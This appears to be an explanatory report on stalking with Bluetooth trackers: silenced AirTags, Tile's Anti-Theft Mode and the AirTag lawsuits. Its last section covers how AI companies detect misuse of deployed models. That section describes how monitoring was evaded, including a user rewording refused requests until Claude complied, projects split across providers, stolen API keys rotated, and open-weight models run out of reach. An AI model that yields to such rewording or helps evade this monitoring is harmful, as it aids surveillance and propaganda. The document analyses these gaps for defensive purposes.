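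The makers of GPS trackers have even less reason to join. Apple and Google's definition of a tracker includes GPS devices, but to comply, a manufacturer would have to add a recognizable Bluetooth broadcast and a speaker to a product that works without them. Delano and colleagues rate GPS trackers as a high risk and strongly encourage their makers to add Bluetooth finding so that phones can detect the trackers, but they acknowledge that this is optional. Because GPS trackers don't rely on other people's phones, their makers don't need access to either company's finding network. Some customers also want a tracker that nobody will notice, and a manufacturer that added alerts might lose those sales to one that didn't.

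## What happens when safeguards are disabled or conflict with theft prevention?

Apple has to explain publicly how an AirTag warns people, because a target who hears one chirp may not otherwise know what the sound means. Stalkers can read the same explanation. Apple calls its safeguards deterrents, and knowing about them probably does put some stalkers off. Others look for a way around the warning, and may buy a tracker with a disabled speaker, turn off the alerts on the target's phone or choose a product that never gives a warning.

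### Silenced trackers

AirTags without a working speaker were on sale within ten months of the launch. MacRumors' *Sale of 'Silent AirTags' on eBay and Etsy Raises Privacy Concerns* (2022) describes them as looking almost identical to ordinary ones. One Etsy seller charged $77.50 for a tag that cost $29 new. According to Screen Rant, the seller marketed it as a way to stop thieves from finding a tag hidden in stolen property. Galperin replied on Twitter that anything that catches a thief in this way is "also a perfect tool for stalking". According to Input's *Stalker-ready 'silent' AirTags are cropping up on Facebook and Etsy*, the seller withdrew the listing, which Etsy appears to have promoted in a Facebook advertisement.

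Apple's safeguard of making AirTags beep created the demand for silenced ones. Malwarebytes' *A worrying Etsy listing reveals the stalking potential of Apple’s AirTags* quotes the explanation that nobody had altered Tiles in this way "because Tiles do not beep in the same way AirTags do".

The trade continued after one listing was removed. In October 2026, Glenn Fleishman, who writes about Apple products, reported in Six Colors' *Silencing AirTags enables stalkers and domestic violence* (2026) that silenced AirTags were on sale all over the internet. Some sellers openly said that silencing helps with unwanted tracking. Apple made the second-generation AirTag louder in January 2026, but iDrop News' *Apple Quietly Releases the 'AirTag 2'* (2026) pointed out that Apple's announcement did not mention protection against tampering.

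### The AirTag Silencer

Fleishman was writing about a new product from Elevation Lab, a well-regarded maker of AirTag cases and mounts. On 30 September 2026 the company announced the AirTag Silencer, a tool that destroyed an AirTag's speaker but left the tracking intact. Its price was $9.99, according to *ElevationLab pulls AirTag Silencer after backlash over stalking concerns* (Mendes, 2026). The tool and a $29 AirTag together cost about half what the Etsy seller had charged for a silent tracker.

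Elevation Lab had a legitimate purpose for the Silencer. Its staff had used AirTags to recover stolen bicycles, and a thief who hears a tag chirp can find it and throw it away. The product description recommended the Silencer for anything whose owner would not want the speaker "tipping off a thief".

Fleishman accepted this account of the company's motives but called the product appalling. He urged Elevation Lab to withdraw it and recall its stock. Galperin told him the product reflected "the mindset that things are more important than people", and said she thought the company had considered the implications and did not care.

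Casey Hopkins, Elevation Lab's chief executive, defended the product to Fleishman by arguing that a determined person could already silence a tag with methods available online. This is true, but a cheap, well-made tool could make silencing much easier, as the AirTag had done for tracking.

Hopkins also said that roughly 200 million AirTags were in use and that "extreme edge cases will make news". Stalkers are probably a tiny share of AirTag owners, but they would be a larger share of the people who want a silent tag. Suppose stalkers use one in 5,000 AirTags, or 40,000, and silence half of them. If 1% of other owners silence theirs to catch thieves, that adds about 2 million silenced tags. Stalkers would then own about 1% of the silenced tags, fifty times their share of all AirTags, and 20,000 targets would have lost one of their two warnings.

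Hopkins's remaining argument was that a person being tracked would still get phone notifications. Many would, but 11 of the 25 Android phones in the German experiment never showed one, and some people have no smartphone. Even a target who gets an alert may struggle to find a tag that cannot make a sound.

On 13 October the company conceded this last point in an email to customers, which Six Colors' *AirTag Silencer, Silenced* (2026) reproduces. Elevation Lab admitted that the tool could help someone track a person "that wouldn't get phone notifications". It had removed the product from sale and promised to use its patent to stop others from making one. Heer (2026), in *Elevation Lab Pulls Its AirTag Silencing Product*, thought it reasonable to silence trackers on things that someone might steal, but still called the withdrawal "excellent news". Fleishman did not know whether his criticism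 had made any difference.

Elevation Lab withdrew the Silencer quickly but left some gaps. The email did not mention recalling Silencers that customers already had. The company's *An apology* appeared on its website under a banner offering a free Silencer with any four-pack, presumably left over from the launch. The patent may keep imitations out of mainstream shops, but it won't stop people from altering tags in other ways.

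### Alerts turned off on the target's phone

An abuser who can unlock the target's phone can stop its tracking alerts without altering the tracker. AppleInsider's *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled* (2026) reported on 28 October that Apple faces a lawsuit over alerts disabled with an iPhone's passcode, and that the suit demands stronger safeguards. The weakness exists whatever the court decides about Apple's responsibility, because an iPhone accepts anyone who enters the passcode as its user.

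Losing the phone alert is probably worse than losing the tag's sound. Suppose alerts reach 80% of targets, 30% would hear the tag, and the two are independent. Then 14% of targets (0.2 × 0.7) get neither warning. Silencing the tag raises this to 20%, while turning off the alerts raises it to 70%. An abuser who does both leaves the target with no automatic warning. The real percentages are unknown, but the example shows why Hopkins could not safely rely on phone notifications to make up for a silent tag.

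Apple could require a face or fingerprint scan before anyone turns off tracking alerts. iPhones already have a feature, Stolen Device Protection, that does not accept the passcode for some sensitive actions and delays others by an hour. But Apple designed it to stop thieves, so by default it relaxes these rules in familiar places such as the user's home. An abuser who lives with the target usually has access to the phone there, so the stricter rules would have to apply everywhere.

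A face scan would stop an abuser who knows only the passcode, but not one who can force the target to unlock the phone. For such cases, the phone could remind its user at unpredictable times that tracking alerts are off, so the abuser could not count on dismissing every reminder. Apple could also replace the general off switch with one that silences alerts only about a particular tag, such as the one on a relative's keys. An abuser could still silence alerts about their own tag, but the phone would continue to warn about other tags.

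Extra security can put a target at risk. Delano and colleagues recommend support for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, because it makes it harder for an abuser to get into the target's accounts remotely. But they warn that an abuser who is often nearby may notice such a measure and become more controlling. A protection that Apple switches on for everyone would be safer in this respect, because having it would not reveal that the target had taken precautions.

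### Trackers outside the shared rules

Stalkers can also avoid alerts by buying an ordinary GPS device, which takes neither technical skill nor access to the target's phone. Each improvement to AirTag alerts makes these devices more attractive to someone who wants to stay hidden.

Tile's safeguard against stalking relies on the target to check for a tracker. Josselin de la Broise of Life360, Tile's parent company, presented it to an IETF meeting in July 2023. His slides, *Tile Scan and Secure* (de la Broise, 2023), describe a manual scan in Tile's app "targeted at survivors of domestic abuse". According to the slides, Tile was also considering automatic scans, which could cause false alarms; a way to make a detected Tile ring, which people could use for pranks; and a shared standard that would spare people from installing many apps. More than two years later, a target still had to install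 the app and start the scan.

Five months before that presentation, Tile had launched a feature that hid some of its trackers even from this scan, to make them better at catching thieves.

### Why the same alert warns a thief

A tag in a stalking target's coat and a tag on a stolen bicycle are both away from their owners and moving with someone else. Neither the tag nor the phone can detect whether that person is a target or a thief. A warning that reliably reaches targets will therefore also reach thieves.

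The wait before an alert involves the same conflict. In the German experiment, half the iPhones took more than about four hours to warn their users, and an AirTag doesn't play its own sound until at least eight hours after it is separated from its owner. This delay may let someone who notices within an hour that their bicycle is gone find it before the thief gets a warning, but it also gives a stalker time to learn where a target lives. If Apple shortened the wait to protect targets, owners would have less time to recover stolen property.

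Apple has mostly put protecting stalking targets ahead of preventing theft. Fleishman acknowledged that this makes AirTags less suitable for recovering stolen things than for finding lost ones. It is still the better choice, because a stolen bicycle is easier to replace than a home whose secret address a stalker has discovered. The bicycle's owner can also buy a good lock and insurance, while a target who gets no warning may have no other way to discover a hidden tracker.

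### Tile's Anti-Theft Mode

Tile tried to help owners recover stolen property while still deterring stalkers. In February 2023, Chris Hulls, Life360's chief executive, argued that anti-stalking features had made Bluetooth trackers much less useful for recovering stolen items, because a thief could scan for the tag and discard it. On 16 February, Tile (2023) announced Anti-Theft Mode, which hid a customer's trackers from Scan and Secure, the company's scan for unknown Tiles.

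Schneier on Security's *Fines as a Security System* quotes a description of what customers had to do in return. They had to verify their identity with a government-issued document and submit a biometric scan to help catch fake ones. They also had to let Tile share their information with the police, and accept a $1 million penalty if a court convicted them of using a Tile for criminal activity. In its announcement, Tile put this more strongly, stating that misuse for stalking "results in a $1 million fine". But a company cannot fine its customers as a court can. Tile would have to collect the money under its contract, and US courts often refuse to enforce contractual penalties that are far larger than the company's own loss.

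Schneier called Tile's solution an "interesting theory" that would not work against attackers without money. The Mozilla Foundation's privacy guide *Tile Trackers* described it as "pretty extreme".

The mode can also falsely reassure people who already suspect that someone is tracking them. A woman about to leave for a refuge might scan her car, find nothing and conclude that it is safe. Tile said it had built the scan for people like her, but a false all-clear could be worse for her than no scan.

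Anti-Theft Mode may not reliably hide a Tile from thieves. A Tile in this mode still has to broadcast so that other customers' phones can help find it. Detection software from another developer could therefore still pick it up, and a thief could use that software as easily as a stalking target could.

Anti-Theft Mode was still part of Tile's service when security researchers analysed the company's protocol in 2025. It's unclear whether Life360 has changed it since. There seem to be no public figures for how many customers have used the mode or how many stolen items it has helped them recover, and no public record of whether anyone has paid the penalty.

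### Identifying the owner or warning the target

Tile's approach relies on deterrence. It assumes that stalkers think about punishment before they plant a tracker, expect to get caught, and have something to lose. If these assumptions hold, deterrence can prevent stalking, even of people who have no phone.

But a penalty deters less if the target is unlikely to find the tracker. Its expected cost to the stalker is the amount multiplied by the chance that the target finds the tracker, the chance that they then go to the police and the chance that a court convicts. Suppose half of all targets find it, a tenth of those go to the police, and a fifth of their reports end in a conviction. The chance of a penalty is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%, so a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $10,000. If hiding the tracker cuts the share of targets who find it to 5%, the expected cost falls to $1,000,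 or to $20 for a stalker with only $20,000 to lose.

A verified identity is most useful when the stalker is a stranger, whom the target could not otherwise name. Targets often suspect a former partner first, and some former partners don't seem to be deterred by leaving a record. The 126 people in New South Wales who bought trackers while under a court order may not have expected anyone to check the sales records, but their purchases make it hard to assume that an identity check would stop a determined former partner.

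Detection works only if the target has a phone with working alerts and can act on a warning safely. It can fail if the stalker has interfered with the phone or chosen a tracker the phone cannot recognize. But it doesn't depend on what the stalker fears or owns, and it can help a target who never goes to the police.

A company can help police identify a tracker's owner and still let people detect the tracker. Apple gives police information about the owner of a tag, and Fortune (2022) reported that this had led police to a suspect, whom they caught and charged. Apple was also adding a setup message saying that AirTags are for tracking items, not people. It did not hide AirTags from the people they might be used to follow. Tile could also have checked its customers' identities while keeping their trackers visible to its scan, though this would not have solved the problem of theft.

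The specification that Apple and Google share allows a narrower solution for some stolen property. Anti-stalking measures are optional for products longer than 30 cm, so a manufacturer could build a silent tracker into a bicycle frame and still comply. This would serve the purpose Elevation Lab gave for the Silencer, and a bicycle is too large to hide in someone's bag. But it would not help the owner of a stolen camera, and an abusive partner who gave someone the bicycle could still track them whenever they rode it.

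## Who is held responsible when a tracker is used for stalking?

The person who plants a tracker can face criminal charges, but usually only if the target discovers it and the police can connect it to someone. Dozens of targets have sued Apple, arguing that better safeguards would have prevented at least some of the harm. The first suit was filed in December 2022, and no court appears to have decided yet whether Apple was at fault.

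### Tracing a tracker to its owner

A target who has found an AirTag can give the police its serial number. The police can send the number to Apple with a subpoena or another valid legal request, and Apple gives them the account holder's details. The police still have to show that the account holder hid the tag, because people lend and lose tags.

Identifying a tracker's owner by its serial number requires the tag itself, because the phone that gives an alert has recorded only a temporary broadcast name, which does not reveal that number. Àine O'Neill and John Kirkman, two of the people suing Apple, describe what can happen next. Judge Vince Chhabria recounted their allegations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Partially Denying and Partially Granting the Motion to Dismiss* (2024). A judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to treat the allegations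 as true, so they had not yet been tested against evidence.

O'Neill alleges that she moved to Los Angeles in 2021 to work in film and television, and that her phone alerted her to an AirTag in late November 2022. She made it play a sound, which seemed to come from under her car, but she, her roommate and a garage could not find it. A second garage said it would have to strip the car, which she could not afford. Apple told her it could not disable the tag unless someone had it in hand. The police agreed that the situation was sinister but said they could not fully help until she had the tag. The alerts continued for more than a month. She never learned who was tracking her, and moved back to Ireland, giving up a recurring television role and a visa with a year left on it.

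Kirkman alleges he had tried to keep his new address from his estranged wife. On Father's Day weekend in 2022 she turned up, banged on the door and stayed for several hours. The next day his iPad alerted him to an unknown AirTag. His daughter had received a similar alert in his car but had not known what it meant. After several days of searching, he found the tag taped inside the rear bumper cover. Kirkman had the tag and a suspect, but he says nothing came of his report to the police.

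Another plaintiff, Roger Hembd, alleges that he heard a faint beep, noticed an altered seam in his son's Batman doll and found an AirTag inside. The last four digits of the owner's phone number matched his wife's. He went to the police, and the district attorney brought charges. Lauren Hughes, who began the lawsuit, also found a tag and suspected a former partner. But she alleges that the police told her they could only read him a cease and desist, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Two women sue Apple, saying stalkers used AirTags to track them*.

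Their accounts don't explain why the results differed so much. Local law may be part of the reason. California's stalking offence requires repeated following or harassment and a credible threat, although a pattern of conduct can imply the threat. A hidden tag may not meet that definition by itself. A separate California law makes it a crime to use an electronic device "to determine the location or movement of a person", whether or not that person is afraid. But it exempts trackers on vehicles whose registered owner has consented, so an abuser who owns the car the target drives may be able to track it legally.

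Laws that name a particular technology may also fail to cover similar devices. In the Oregon case where a vehicle inspection uncovered an AirTag, Sellers, citing the woman's lawsuit, reports that police charged her former boyfriend with stalking using a GPS device. An AirTag has no GPS receiver, so unless the law defines "GPS device" broadly, a defence lawyer might argue that it doesn't cover AirTags.

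A target who finds a tag also has to decide what to do with it. The plaintiffs allege that removing the battery alerts the owner, and that police agencies have warned that handling it can contaminate the tag as evidence. Recording the serial number before touching the battery is therefore safer, at least for someone in no immediate danger.

### Apple's duty to people who never bought an AirTag

MacRumors' *California AirTag Lawsuit Widened to Include Dozens More Stalking Cases* (2023) reported that many more people had joined Hughes's suit by October 2023 and wanted a court order over how Apple designs and sells AirTags.

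In March 2024, Chhabria dismissed most of the 38 plaintiffs' claims. He let Kirkman, O'Neill and a third plaintiff, Hollye Humphreys, continue with claims for negligence and defective design under California law. He decided only that their allegations, if true, could support those claims. He called this "a close question" and wrote that Apple might ultimately be right that the law did not require it to do more.

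To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the plaintiff's injury. In California, everyone has a duty to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. Courts can exempt a category of conduct, but only if public policy clearly supports doing so. They decide using factors from a 1968 case, *Rowland v. Christian*. Three concern the harm: whether it was foreseeable, how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered it, and how closely it is connected to what the defendant did. The others are moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden that a duty would place on the defendant and the community, and the availability of insurance.

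Apple relied mainly on *Modisette v. Apple*, a 2018 case about a crash in which a driver was distracted by FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app. The injured family argued that Apple should have designed the iPhone to prevent this. A California appeal court agreed that such crashes were foreseeable but exempted Apple from the duty. Chhabria applied the same factors to AirTags and reached different results.

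| Factor | iPhones and distracted driving | AirTags and stalking |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable harm | Favours a duty | Favours a duty |
| Connection between the product and the harm | Weighs against a duty | Weighs against a duty, but far less strongly |
| Preventing future harm | Favours a duty | Favours a duty |
| Burden on the company and the community | Weighs heavily against a duty | Does not justify an exemption |

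He also thought that moral blame favoured imposing a duty on Apple, because it controls the design and profits from every sale, while targets have little power over what their stalkers use.

Apple's best argument was that an AirTag merely makes stalking possible, just as an iPhone makes it possible to be distracted while driving. Chhabria accepted that there was "real attenuation" between product and harm, since a stalker has to choose to misuse the tag. But he counted fewer steps than in a distracted-driving crash, where the driver also has to look at the phone, miss a hazard and hit someone. And a tracker's only function, locating things, directly causes the harm.

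The last point is weaker than it seems, because a kitchen knife also has only one function. Commenters at MacRumors asked whether a knife's seller would be liable for a stabbing, and a better reply to them is that a duty of care requires only what is reasonable. A knife maker can do almost nothing to protect the victim of an attack, whereas Apple can make a tag warn the person being tracked, and already does.

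The burden on companies was a main reason the appeal court exempted Apple in *Modisette*. If Apple had to prevent its products from distracting drivers, makers of maps and cosmetics might have to as well. California also allows drivers to use phones in some circumstances. Chhabria saw no similar risk of a duty spreading from trackers to other products, and no state policy in favour of tracking people without their consent. Apple asked him to consider the value of its whole finding network, which lets parents check that a child is going to school. He answered that the rest of the network would work the same if Apple stopped making AirTags.

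Apple also argued that because it had added safeguards, the court should ask whether stalking was foreseeable despite them. Chhabria thought this confused whether Apple had a duty to take care with whether it had met that duty. He answered the objection that Apple has no duty to control other people by saying that the plaintiffs were complaining about Apple's own design, not asking it to control stalkers.

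He described the duty as applying to makers of tracking devices, so his reasoning could also apply to a company that sells GPS trackers with no alerts. But he is a federal judge interpreting California law, and the state's courts do not have to follow his interpretation.

### What a better alert would have prevented

Apple can be liable even when a stalker commits a crime with an AirTag. Under California law, someone else's wrongdoing relieves a company of liability only if both the wrongdoing and the resulting injury were unforeseeable. Each plaintiff must still connect their harm to a particular flaw in the AirTag.

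Chhabria found enough of a connection in three of the accounts. Kirkman got an alert a day after his wife did and did not understand it. A louder sound might have helped him find the tag sooner. O'Neill got an alert after the stalker had learned where she lived and worked, and nobody could switch the tag off remotely. Humphreys ignored alerts for three days because she did not know what an AirTag was. She then made the tag beep, found it in the back seat and used the last digits of the owner's phone number to confirm that it was her ex-husband's.

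These allegations were enough for the case to continue, but proving them would be much harder. Suppose Kirkman's wife attached the tag to his car while he was at work. His phone could not detect that the tag was following him until he drove off, and even AirGuard took about half an hour to warn users in the earlier tests. A short drive home would have revealed his address before any warning. A clear alert that evening might still have given him time to prepare before she arrived. A jury would have to decide which harm an alert could have prevented, and for that it would need to know when she planted the tag.

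That date may be hard to establish. According to the Hughes lawsuit, Apple Store employees could not tell her how long the tag had been on her car. Apple's encryption prevents the company from reading old location reports to find out. The stalker's own phone or messages might help, if the police or the plaintiff's lawyers can get them.

The claim against Apple is weaker if the safeguards worked. Chhabria dismissed Hembd's claim because the alert and the beep seemed to have more or less worked. In November 2024 he dismissed Marissa Maginnis's claim for the same reason, according to Courthouse News' *Class thinned in Apple AirTag stalker suit*. She had received an alert on the day her ex-husband allegedly planted a tag, then found and disabled it. A later alert led her to a second tag in her son's pencil bag. In the same ruling, Chhabria reinstated the claim of a woman who had not understood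 her alert and found the tag only about two months later.

This rule seems sensible. Apple can reduce its liability by making its alerts faster and clearer, because the plaintiffs did not argue that selling trackers is always negligent. But the rule also leaves people like Hembd and Maginnis with a claim only against the stalker, however frightened they were.

### Is the design itself defective?

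Chhabria applied a different test to the design claim, the risk-benefit test, under which a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The plaintiff first has to show that the design caused the injury. Apple then has to show that the benefits are greater, given the cost and feasibility of a safer design. California courts can also consider whether a product is less safe than its ordinary buyers expect, but Chhabria ruled this out because AirTags endanger the people whom buyers track, not the buyers.

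Apple objected that the plaintiffs had not proposed a feasible alternative. Chhabria answered that they did not have to, because the manufacturer usually has that information, and that they had suggested several improvements anyway. Apple also argued that this kind of claim covers only physical harm to people or property, not distress. Chhabria found that the cases Apple cited distinguished physical harm from financial losses and did not address emotional harm.

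Apple could probably defend a delay before the alert more easily than alert text that people did not understand. It could justify the delay by showing how many false alarms a shorter one would cause, but clearer wording would cost almost nothing and need not cause more false alarms.

A louder speaker also looks feasible, because Apple added one to the second-generation AirTag without raising the price. In US federal courts, however, plaintiffs generally cannot use a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective. They may use it to show that the improvement was feasible, if Apple disputes that. Although this rule is frustrating for plaintiffs, it helps future stalking targets, because without it a company might hesitate to fix a product while people were suing over it.

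### Claims that did not fit

Chhabria dealt with the remaining claims in *Order Partially Granting Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), issued the same day. Under California's tracking law, the plaintiffs had to allege that Apple itself used the tags to determine people's locations, but they had alleged only that the tags reported locations to their owners. Apple's decision to run a network whose data it cannot read would therefore probably help it defend against such a claim, although Chhabria did not need to decide whether the encryption works as Apple describes.

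Consumer protection law was also a poor fit, because it mostly protects customers and the stalkers, not the plaintiffs, had bought the AirTags. The plaintiffs accused Apple of calling the AirTag "stalker-proof", but none of them claimed to have seen the phrase and relied on it.

The other 33 plaintiffs had trouble because they lived outside California and had not specified which state's law applied to their claims, when more than 20 states' laws might have mattered. They could amend the complaint, and in November 2024 Chhabria let most iPhone users proceed under California law, because Apple's software licence specifies it. Android users outside California had never accepted that licence, so they were less likely to be able to use California law against Apple, and he dismissed at least some of their claims. Android users also received the fewest automatic warnings, and a lawyer for the plaintiffs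 had said that they made up about half of the class.

### From one lawsuit to dozens

Hughes and the other plaintiffs had hoped to represent everyone in the United States whom a stalker had tracked with an AirTag. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of a large group, and the result binds all its members. MLex's *Plaintiffs seek class certification in US AirTag stalking suit against Apple* (2026) describes three proposed classes: iPhone and other iOS users, people without iOS devices, and people who had downloaded Apple's Tracker Detect app for Android.

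Chhabria refused to certify any of them in March 2026. According to MacRumors, he cited differences between state laws and between individual stalking incidents. The November 2024 rulings illustrate the differences between incidents. One trial could not easily decide the claims of both Maginnis, who got an alert the same day, and someone who had unknowingly carried a tag for two months.

He also refused to let the plaintiffs seek a court order against Apple on behalf of a class. Top Class Actions (2026) reports that they could not show that stalkers would track them with AirTags again, so they lacked standing, the legal right to ask for such an order. That reasoning makes it hard for anyone to demand a safer design in court, because people who have found a tag may be unable to prove that it will happen again, and people who are being tracked now may not know it.

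At a hearing before the decision, Chhabria compared the case to lawsuits over sexual assaults by Uber drivers, which went ahead as separate suits with shared preparation (Atkins, 2026, *Apple AirTag Judge Compares Fight To Uber Sex Assault MDL*). This looks like a better model for AirTag cases because lawyers could share documents and expert evidence about the alerts, then argue each plaintiff's injuries separately.

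The plaintiffs sued Apple again in May. MacRumors counted more than 30 individual suits, including a new one by Hughes. She says she had to move several times and pay for therapy, a security camera, a guard dog and a firearm. Tonya Harris, whom Top Class Actions describes as an Ohio sheriff, alleges that an ex-boyfriend tracked her in 2022. She found the tag under her car's carpet with Tracker Detect, so the app could help someone who thought to run a scan.

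More suits followed in other states. MacTech's *two detroit women are suing apple over alleged airtags stalking* (2026) reports that two women in the Detroit area sued on 10 August over tracking by their exes. They accuse Apple of negligence, defective design, invasion of privacy and breaking Michigan's consumer protection law, and want a jury trial. The Oregon woman sued in September, as did a Louisiana woman who does not know who tracked her. The Louisiana woman's lawyers announced her suit in Bradley/Grombacher's *Lawsuit Filed Against Apple Alleging AirTag Design Enabled Covert Tracking* (2026). The October suit raises a newer design question about alerts that someone can turn off with a passcode.

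According to Sellers's summary, Apple responds that it condemns malicious tracking, helps the police, warns both iPhone and Android users, and should not have to pay for other people's intentional crimes. The new cases will test that argument under several states' laws, and Chhabria's ruling does not bind the judges who hear them.

### What the lawsuits have achieved

So far, the lawsuits have been most useful as a source of evidence. Once Chhabria let three plaintiffs continue, they could demand documents from Apple. The later complaints quote Apple's internal remarks about safeguards and cite the 40,000 stalking reports, which outsiders would probably not have learned about otherwise.

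It is harder to show that the lawsuits made AirTags safer. Apple had announced several of its improvements before Hughes sued, so those were more likely responses to press coverage and criticism from domestic violence specialists. The suit may have added to the pressure for a shared standard with Google, but both companies had other reasons to cooperate.

Damages might not affect Apple much either. If 30 plaintiffs each won $1 million, Apple would owe $30 million. Elevation Lab estimates that about 200 million AirTags are in use, so that would be about 15 cents per AirTag. A ruling that the design was defective would matter more than the payment, because many other people stalked with AirTags could rely on the same evidence.

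Such a ruling could take years. Hughes's stalker allegedly hid a tag in the wheel well of her car in October 2021, and she had to file a new suit in May 2026. Apple changed the AirTag's sound and alerts several times in between. If her case reaches trial, the jury will have to judge the safeguards that existed when she was a target, even though new AirTags have different ones.

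## How do AI companies detect misuse of models already in use?

Apple cannot read the locations its tags report, so it mostly learns of stalking from targets and the police. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can read what users type, because the model has to process that text to answer. The company can therefore do misuse monitoring, which means examining the use of a deployed AI system for signs of harmful activity. But it usually cannot see what happens to an answer once the user copies it elsewhere.

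Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse of the company's Claude models, lists four sources of leads: automated detection tools, the staff who enforce its rules, partner organizations and public information. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini, also investigate misuse and publish reports on it.

### From one request to a network of accounts

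Suppose a man wants to find a former partner who has moved away. He asks a chatbot to help him word a message to her cousin, list the schools in a town, and sort public social media posts by date. Each request has many innocent explanations.

The first check covers individual requests and replies. A classifier, usually a smaller AI model trained to recognize prohibited content, scores the request and often the reply. Google says it protects Gemini with classifiers, safeguards inside the model and account bans. Anthropic also uses probes, simple detectors that read the main model's internal calculations as it works. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover behaviour typical of the most dangerous users.

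These checks can stop an answer before the user sees it, but they work best when a request states its purpose. Code that collects social media posts, for example, looks much the same whether it is for a marketing firm or a security agency. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two units linked to Iranian security agencies. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software.

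The second check covers a whole conversation or account. In one Chinese case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing dissent, and the user reworded the request until Claude produced guidance naming ten private citizens to "control". A check on the last request alone would have missed the earlier refusal. Rewording is a useful warning sign, although honest users also reword requests that a model wrongly refuses. In a related case, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

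A check on the whole account could connect the man's questions about the cousin, the schools and the posts, but his reason for asking would still be a guess. A woman who wants to know whether her violent ex has moved near her children's school might ask very similar questions.

Third, companies look for linked accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news in batches of 15 headlines and three invented stories. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches. If the accounts shared the work evenly, each produced only three or four batches, which might not have stood out, but the identical format was much easier to recognize across all 29.

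Investigators also link accounts through shared network addresses and other infrastructure. This can implicate innocent people, since thousands of strangers may use the same virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides a user's own address. It can also point to the wrong person when someone uses stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month and rotated them, so the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

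The fourth stage is human review. Investigators can compare an account's activity with company records, news reports and websites, which a classifier usually can't do. They linked three Iranian propaganda accounts to state institutions partly because the users kept naming their employers in conversations. But review takes time. The 832 cyber accounts alone averaged 16 a week, and Anthropic wrote a summary of each.

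Finally, companies learn of misuse from outside tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform, which led Anthropic to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Outsiders can see what happens after text leaves the chatbot, but they may not notice misuse. A stalking target will rarely know which chatbot, if any, her stalker uses, so she is unlikely to send such a tip.

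### Projects spread over several services

Someone can also split a project between different companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly catching people who seemed to use several AI models, including a Russian operation that had ChatGPT write prompts for video generators. Four months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) said more broadly that such activity is seldom limited to one platform. The Bangladeshi user probably used another company's image generator, since Claude wrote 1,500 image prompts but could not generate the images.

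When someone spreads a harmful project across several companies' models, each company sees only part of it. A rule that requires several suspicious requests may never trigger, and a reviewer who reads one part may reasonably find nothing wrong with it. Better classifiers don't solve this, because the missing evidence is on another company's servers.

The company also can't monitor what its customers build. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks for the state intelligence service. The finished platform uses an AI model on the agency's own premises to write dossiers on phone users. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended the design work but did not affect the platform. The local model was presumably open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. The developer of an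 open-weight model receives no requests from people who run it themselves, so the developer can't do any of these checks.

### What the companies found in 2026

Anthropic's latest threat report, published in September 2026, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The influence campaigns among them show that a company can learn of misuse in very different ways.

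| Case | How Anthropic found it | Earliest dated sign of activity | What Anthropic could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Existing investigations in the region | Mid-2025 | Who paid for the articles |
| Articles for Russian state media | Internal detection | Before Moldova's election in September 2025 | What share of the outlets' output involved Claude |
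| Election manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia | Internal detection | May 2026 | Whether the platform's claimed views were real |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Internal investigation | None given | Which channels published all of the output |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | None given | Who was behind it |

The dates suggest that some operations lasted for months. On 11 September 2025 the French agency's sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another. If the agency was already using Claude then, it kept its account for at least another 11 weeks, because the report covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted in December or later. Anthropic still says it stopped the network early, since the sites had not yet attracted a real audience. That is a reasonable way to judge a propaganda campaign, but one correct answer from a model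 on the first day could be enough to harm someone in hiding.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America that ran a fake research centre and an Iranian operation that used invented journalists. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the Russian operators use its models to create campaign material. They mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for a superior.

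Those reports gave OpenAI an unusual view of the whole operation, though operators may exaggerate their success to their bosses. One action described in the reports took place in May, five months before OpenAI announced the bans. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the centre published appeared to be original work by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians. A search for AI-generated propaganda would have missed it. In August, by contrast, an investigation started from AI-generated posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains how those posts led to a fake think tank and a website full of copied academic work.

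Google has a wider view because it also investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google security firm that helps organizations after an attack. Google reported that, for the first time, it had found an attacker with an exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The exploit targeted a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that. The November edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), covers misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini, and describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work on their own.

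Working with victims can reveal attacks made with a rival's model or an open-weight one, which monitoring Gemini would miss. But this only works if the victim notices the attack and asks for help.

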